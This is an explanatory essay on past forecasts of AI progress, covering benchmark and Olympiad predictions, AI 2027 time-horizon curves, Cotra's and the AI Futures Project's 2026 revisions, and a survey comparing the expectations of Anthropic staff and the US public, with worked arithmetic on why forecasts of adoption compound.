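Several groups of forecasters have made dated, numerical predictions about AI that proved measurably wrong. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict benchmark scores for June 2022. They predicted 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, the multiple-choice test, they predicted 57.1% and the actual score was 67.5%. But they overestimated progress on a test of whether image recognition withstands deliberate tampering.

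The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022. Its participants included AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four benchmarks, both groups thought progress as fast as what occurred was unlikely, though the specialists gave it a higher average probability (24.6%) than the superforecasters did (9.7%).

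People who study AI progress full time have made errors in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled finding arguments for a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025 fairly compelling, but GPT-5 had just reached a little over two hours. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, included a curve for the 80% horizon. A commenter on tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, read the curve as forecasting four hours by the end of the year, whereas GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes.

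Cotra then made the opposite error and forecast too little progress. In January 2026 she predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, she called this forecast much too conservative and raised her guess to over 100 hours.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
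|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's panel, 2021 | 12.7% on MATH in June 2022 | 50.3% | Too slow |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | 8.6% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Achieved in July 2025 | Too slow |
| *AI 2027* curve, April 2025 | 80% horizon of 4 hours by end of 2025 | 25 minutes in August 2025 | Too fast |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% horizon of 24 hours by end of 2026 | About a working week in November | Too slow |
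| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours | About a working week in November | Possibly too fast |

Cotra's two guesses are hard to score because METR has since changed its tasks. Assuming a 40-hour working week, the result was at the edge of her original range and less than half her revised figure. She seems to have overcorrected in response to one impressive release.

### The revisions of 2026

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, publishes updated forecasts every few months, along with its reasons for changing them. Its researchers had pushed their dates back after *AI 2027*, and by early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo expected an "automated coder" in late 2029. The term means AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his forecast to mid-2028.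 The change was partly due to faster horizon growth and partly due to Kokotajlo's impression of Opus 4.6, which led him to think an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one year instead of three.

In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that it was unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They switched to extrapolating how much AI speeds up engineers, and their forecast dates hardly changed.

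Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. All of them now expect that a company will be able to replace the best human AI researchers with AI in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* (November 2026).

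An outcome that had only a 4% chance under a model is a good reason to doubt that model. But the new forecasts depend heavily on a single estimate with a wide range, and on a report from which Anthropic removed much of the evidence. If the true acceleration is 1.3 times, the case for 2027 is much weaker. The milestones also concern what AI could do if people let it, and even an AI that outperforms every expert would still need permission to practise law.

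### What Anthropic's staff and the public expect

Some disagreement about the future of AI is about what it will be able to do, and some is about how people will use it. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, tried to separate the two by asking Anthropic's staff and the American public mostly the same questions in August 2026. They surveyed 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

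| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of my working hours that AI will be able to do by 2030 | 28% of hours | 75% of hours |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

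The two groups had similar views of what AI can do now. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The researchers conclude that the groups differ more in their experience of AI than in their theories of the economy.

Anthropic's economic model, described in *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, takes AI's ability and the extent of its use as separate inputs. Running the model on each person's answers gave a median implied growth rate for the US economy in 2030 of 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the difference. The two groups therefore disagree partly about the present, which people can also misjudge.

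Staff may be better informed, but they also have a financial interest in AI's success. The public's figure of 5.4% is also high, at about twice the usual growth rate. Probably few of these people would have given such a figure if asked directly. Modest-sounding answers about ability, use and time saved can combine into a forecast that the respondent wouldn't recognise.

### From a forecast of ability to a forecast of use

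Combining several steps can also make a likely-sounding outcome unlikely. In an invented example, a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that by 2028 a model will be able to compare indemnity terms reliably. If it can, there is a 60% chance that a typical law firm will know. If the firm knows, there is a 50% chance that it will adopt the model for this work. The chance that all three happen is

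0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 24%

The forecaster gives every step at least a 50% chance, but the use itself only a 24% chance. Small errors in the estimates also compound. If each estimate is 10 points too high, the true chance is 14%, and if each is 10 points too low, it is 38%. If the forecaster were sure that the model had the ability, the 24% would rise only to 30%, but if they were sure that a firm that knew about the ability would adopt it, the 24% would rise to 48%. Better forecasts of ability, which receive most of the attention, would therefore do little to settle whether the use will happen in this example.

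The multiplication works only if each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. An ability that makes headlines is easier to learn about than one that gets little coverage, so a forecaster can't take the 60% from an average over past technologies.

This arithmetic suggests why people might expect abilities too late and their use too early. Ability has been growing exponentially, but people who remember last year's failures tend to expect next year's model to be only slightly better. Once a convincing demonstration persuades them that the ability exists, they put the chance of use near 80% when it should be 24%.

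The record only partly supports this. The large panels underestimated how fast ability would improve, but specialists have erred in both directions. The best-known failed forecast about use is Geoffrey Hinton's. In 2016 he advised that we stop training radiologists, because AI would do better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. American hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025. The outside experts who made forecasts for METR's first developer trial also overestimated how much AI would help. But ChatGPT spread faster than OpenAI had expected, so forecasters may not overestimate use when individuals can adopt a free and simple tool. We have few cases to judge by, since forecasters seldom attach numbers and dates to predictions about use.

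The accuracy of a forecast may depend as much on the kind of question as on the forecasters' habits. Nearly all the forecasts that underestimated how fast AI abilities would improve were about benchmarks and contests, which have clear right answers and so are easy to score and to train for. If Naam is right about the gap between benchmarks and ordinary work, a person could underestimate next year's scores and still overestimate what the model will do for a law firm, even without counting the time people at the firm need to learn about it or approve it.
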